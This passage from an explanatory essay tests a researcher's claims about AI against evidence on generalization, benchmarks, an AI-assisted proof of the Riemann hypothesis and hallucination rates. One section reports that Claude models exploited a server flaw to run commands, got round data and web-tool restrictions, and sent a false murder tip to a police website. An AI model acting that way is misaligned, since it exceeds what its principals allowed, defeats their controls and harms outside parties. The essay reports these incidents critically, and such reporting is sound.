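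This is consistent with the earlier Othello result. The full board can be present in the network's internal numbers without the network relying on it when it learns something new. Similarly, a pupil can recite a formula but not think of using it in an unfamiliar problem.

Neither study is decisive for today's chatbots. The orbit network wasn't trained on text, whereas chatbots have been trained on many statements of Newton's laws and can apply them to a textbook problem. The fruit study used language models, but the three it examined most closely were small and had no further training as assistants. *From Word to World* (2025) similarly found that language models trained to predict what happens next in text-based environments can keep track of a situation over many steps, but how robustly they do so depends on how well the training covered the situations they meet. On this evidence, Buijsman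 was wrong if he meant that computers have no grasp at all of how anything works. He may still be right that their grasp isn't general, since a model can fail to use the grasp it has, or make excellent predictions without it.

### Buijsman's own test of ChatGPT

Buijsman later helped measure how well a language model answers experts' questions. For *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024) invited 900 academics at Delft, and 198 took part. Each supplied one question at bachelor's level, one at master's level and one open research question, 594 in total. The team asked the first version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, these questions between December 2022 and March 2023. The academics then rated the answers to their own questions on nine criteria, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

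| Criterion | Bachelor's | Master's | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness | 3.76 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| Completeness | 3.51 | 2.93 | 2.85 |

A score of 4 for correctness meant "mostly correct" and 3 meant "partly correct". ChatGPT's lowest average, 2.11, was for critical attitude, which measured whether it questioned its own results. The academics rated 37 answers completely incorrect, but ChatGPT never replied that it didn't know. Some academics complained that its answers to the research questions listed the established literature without interpreting it.

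The low score for critical attitude is weaker evidence than it seems, because most questions didn't ask for critical reflection and about half the participants found the criterion inapplicable. The raters also knew that the answers came from ChatGPT, and the study included no student answers for comparison. It is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has since replaced the model several times.

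The paper's abstract nevertheless calls ChatGPT "arguably able to comprehend and generate text", while the discussion finds that the program lacks the clear understanding of concepts that teachers expect from students. Six people wrote the paper, so some phrases may not reflect Buijsman's own view. But the abstract's description is very different from the interview's "totally lacking", and it is more defensible.

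### Does the danger lie in how people use AI?

Buijsman told TU Delft that "the greatest danger of artificial intelligence lies in how we use it". Street cameras with face recognition can help find missing children, but the Chinese state also uses them to monitor the Uyghurs. He thought AI becomes dangerous when people accept its results without question. As an example of good practice, he cited an insurance company in New Zealand that lets an algorithm approve claims but not reject them. If the algorithm does not approve a claim, human assessors judge it without the computer's help. About two years after joining the university, he complained to Delta that public debate was about AI taking over the world, while governments were already using it to decide who gets benefits.

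Those uses are no less important now. But Buijsman's account assumes that a person decides what to do with a program's result, while agents can act before anyone has seen a result.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the American company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites and servers. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form or exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it got round restrictions on data or on its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the company describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't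 complete a task as given.

These cases fit badly with the idea that computers have no grasp of how the world works, because finding a way round a restriction takes good practical knowledge of software and websites. The problem concerns what people mean. Someone who asks for a piece of data usually also means "but don't break in to get it", and a human assistant would normally know that without being told. Claude may have failed to infer this limit, or it may have understood the limit and gone past it anyway. Better understanding would help only in the first case.

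Buijsman could reply that people still chose to deploy the systems. Anthropic's staff connected the models to the live internet and wrote the tasks. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, the company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. It also points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

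The reply is correct about responsibility, since a company can't blame its model, but it is too broad as an account of where the danger comes from. Every technology is used because somebody decides to use it, so in that sense even the danger of a bridge with a design fault lies in its use. It is more helpful to ask who could have prevented the harm. The company using the insurance algorithm can prevent harm by having people review rejections. With persistence, much depends on the developer, and Anthropic says it is changing how it trains its models. It has also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring.

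Even a careful recipient does not always get a chance to question an AI's output. On 18 July 2026, during a test on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

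## Can AI handle new cases and produce new ideas?

Most of the mistakes Buijsman describes are failures to generalize, or perform well on cases that differ from the training data. Examples include the unfamiliar dog breed and the overturned truck, though the truck comes from Recruitment Tech's introduction to his talk, not from a quote. He also told TU Delft that the first Teslas missed stop signs partly covered by a sticker and had trouble recognizing people with dark skin as people.

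### Checking the examples

The dog example is realistic. In August 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a set of tests called BREEDS. They trained networks to recognise a broad category from some of its members and then tested them on other members, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. The networks' accuracy fell sharply, much more than people's did.

The stop-sign example probably mixes two experiments. In 2018, American researchers stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in about 85% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They had trained the network themselves, and it wasn't Tesla's. They had also calculated where to put the stickers, using the same calculus that adjusts weights in training, so a random sticker of the same size would probably have done much less harm. In February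 2020, the security company McAfee tested real Teslas by putting a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read it as 85, and one began to accelerate. Teslas had no feature for stopping at stop signs until that April.

The claim about dark skin also resembles a 2019 finding about other systems. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested standard pedestrian detectors, but not a Tesla, and found that they were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin.

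The truck crash did happen, on 1 June 2020, when a Tesla Model 3 on a motorway in Taiwan drove into the roof of a white truck lying across the lanes. The driver, who was unhurt, told police that Autopilot was on. It is less certain that the network had failed to recognise an unusual view of a truck. Driver-assistance systems of the time often ignored stationary objects on radar so that they would not brake for bridges and signs. If that was the cause, a design choice was at least partly to blame.

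### Why training finds shortcuts

Training rewards whatever separates the training examples, which may not be what defines the thing. Suppose a single unit has one input for dog-like shape and one for grass. In every training picture of a dog, the shape input is 1 and the grass input is 2, because grass fills more of the picture. In the pictures without dogs, both are 0. The weights start at zero, and each update changes them in proportion to their inputs, so the grass weight grows twice as fast. Training ends with weights of 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for grass:

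1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1

The unit makes no errors on its training data, but a dog on a beach scores 0.2 and an empty lawn scores 0.8. Variety in the training data matters more than quantity here. Another million pictures of dogs on grass would change nothing, while a few pictures of empty lawns would push the grass weight towards zero.

Real networks do the same. In 2016, researchers at the University of Washington deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and it learned to label pictures with snow as wolves. German researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People choosing between the two went by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network did so only 22% of the time. This has changed a lot with scale, and in 2023 a much larger Google network went by shape 87%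 of the time.

### Image classifiers on fresh pictures

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley measured how much image classifiers depend on their familiar test pictures. They built a new test set for ImageNet, the standard image collection of the time, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The accuracy of one of the best networks fell from 82.9% on the old test to 72.2% on the new one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the drop did not come from developers tuning their networks to the old test. In 2020, another team found that the new pictures were slightly harder because of a statistical bias in how the Berkeley group had selected them. After the team corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

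Harder pictures caused a much larger drop. For a test called ObjectNet, also from 2019, people photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side. The accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

By 2025, Meta's Perception Encoder scored about 85% on the original ImageNet test, 80% on the Berkeley version and 88% on ObjectNet. Its ObjectNet score is the highest partly because that test has fewer categories to choose from. The drop on the Berkeley pictures had roughly halved, and accuracy no longer collapsed when objects were shown at odd angles. But Meta had trained the network on billions of captioned pictures, which surely included many chairs on their sides. Developers have made networks better at generalizing, but they have also trained them on so much that fewer things are unfamiliar, and we can't tell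 from test scores alone how much each change contributed.

### Puzzles with new rules

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, that was meant to make memorised answers useless. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, every blue square might drop to the bottom of its column. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

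In 2020, the best program in a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet's organisation replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each new puzzle within two attempts, and the average test-taker scored 60%. The leading models first scored in the low single digits, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026.

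The third version, from March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the goal as well as the rules. People could complete all of them, but leading models scored below 1% at launch. The scoring is severe, since a model that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for a level, not 10%. The launch scores are also nine months old and a poor guide to what models can do now, because on the second version models went from almost nothing to well above the average person in eleven months.

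These results support a narrower version of Buijsman's point. AI systems did badly each time the type of puzzle was new and improved quickly once developers knew what to train for, while people needed no such preparation. Each hidden puzzle still had its own rule, so the later scores do show generalization, but to new puzzles of a familiar kind.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Handling a new puzzle is easier than having a new idea. Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Wiggers opened his 2025 lecture with this remark, quoting it from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think.

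Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued that Lovelace had described the machine she knew and had no evidence about what later ones might do. He answered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught. He thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never surprise us, and he replied that machines surprised him all the time. He added that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees all their consequences. At the end of the paper, he proposed machines that learn, and said their teacher would often know little about what was going on inside them.

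The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy later turned the objection into a "Lovelace Test". According to a review in Silicon Reckoner, a newsletter about mathematics and machines, a program passes if it can repeatedly produce work that is new, surprising and valuable, and if its programmer can't explain how it did so. The difficult condition is that the result must also express more than the creativity of the programmer or of whoever assembled the data. The condition about explaining is now too easy to meet, because nobody can fully explain the output of a large neural network, even when that output is dull.

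Buijsman's own answer is not known, and the only hint of what his chapter on creativity argues is its title, "Creativity from a chip". In the interview with TU Delft, he included music and art among the things AI now makes. He also expected neural networks to take over boring routine tasks and leave people more time for creative ones, which suggests he thought creative work would remain mostly human.

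### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is much harder to reconcile with that view than a computer-made song is. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for large enough s. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

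The zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of about 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't be larger than about 550, and similar limits apply however far one counts.

Claude had already tried the problem without a mathematician guiding it. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version had failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this bound to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of Claude check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to prove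 the full hypothesis with these methods.

Even a result of 100% would not have been enough, because infinitely many zeros could still be in the wrong place. For comparison, only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers are squares, and the share shrinks towards zero as the range grows. In that sense, non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many squares.

Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept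 the proof.

#### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof builds on a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler, related problem. To show that an equation has at most a certain number of solutions, one builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. If it is zero ten times over at each one, as (x − 3)¹⁰ is at 3, there can be at most 100. Mathematicians detect this repetition, called multiplicity, by differentiating the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

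Alpöge divides the credit fairly clearly in an account that *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. He had in mind a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. His best example is Claude's proposal to replace the missing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each link would replace one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, so 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge thought this proposal would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there were tens of such moments.

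The timeline Mowshowitz summarises runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge had been working with Claude for some months by then. He works for Anthropic, and his account is the main evidence of who did what, but he had little reason to understate his own part in solving a problem he cared about deeply.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that current AI could not have produced the result without the human contribution. The August attempt gives some support to his view, since Claude fell well short on its own, although the two attempts may have used different versions of the model. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta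 Magazine report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

Marcus, writing two days after the release, also objects that the result is hardly elegant and that, as far as he had heard, it had produced no new techniques. Part of this objection was soon out of date. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that also passed the checks and was about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. A readable explanation is taking longer, and mathematicians do not yet understand the proof well, though they know it is correct. Rubinstein's own 265-page draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright.

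#### Was it original?

Lovelace's remark doesn't fit this case. Nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis, so nobody could have ordered a machine to carry out the steps. The proof also meets Turing's standard, because it surprised the person who knew the work best.

Du Sautoy's last condition is more debatable. The proof uses Stepanov's idea and, according to a number theorist quoted by Quanta, most of the number theory of the past 50 years, all of which came from people. But a human mathematician would have relied on the same work, and nobody would call the proof unoriginal for that reason. It is less clear whether Claude could have found the general direction, which came from Alpöge. He also chose the problem, though in August Claude's developers had simply assigned it. So AI can produce new ideas, including some that experts find startling, but a good mathematician's sense of where to look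 still mattered a great deal in November 2026.

Marcus has a better objection to drawing wide conclusions from this. Lean tells a mathematician for certain whether a proof works, and Claude could build on Mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics written by people over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like this. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else. The comparison is unfair to Claude, since Deep Blue could only play chess, but he is right that a reliable checker makes a big difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, agrees about the checker but disagrees with Marcus about how much can't be definitely tested. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the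 work of improving AI.

### Is AI moving more slowly than people think?

When TU Delft asked about fears that algorithms would take over the world or people's jobs, Buijsman replied that things were "generally moving far more slowly than we think". He was talking about AI's effects on society as well as its abilities, and the two have moved at different speeds.

He was wrong about AI's abilities in mathematics. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems whose top tier contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When that tier opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved,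 and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

Experts had expected slower progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with excellent records gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for the hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the announcement.

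Expectations then rose. According to Mowshowitz, the chance on betting markets that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be solved before 2028 went from 5% to over 50% within a week, which he considers an overreaction. Buijsman's sentence is about progress relative to expectations, so it could become true again if expectations rise too far.

His remark holds up better for AI's effects outside mathematics. Marcus points out that Anthropic's share price hardly moved after the proof, and quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn as saying that solving the hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract. Williams thinks AI may be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding.

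Progress has also been uneven on a question Buijsman told TU Delft he was researching: how certain an algorithm is of its result. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often, when they don't answer correctly, they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

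Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and responds "I don't know" to about 12. At 4%, it gives about one wrong answer. In the Delft study that Buijsman co-wrote, the first version of ChatGPT never answered "I don't know", so the best of these models are a great improvement. But OpenAI's model still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer, two months after its predecessor solved almost all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath.
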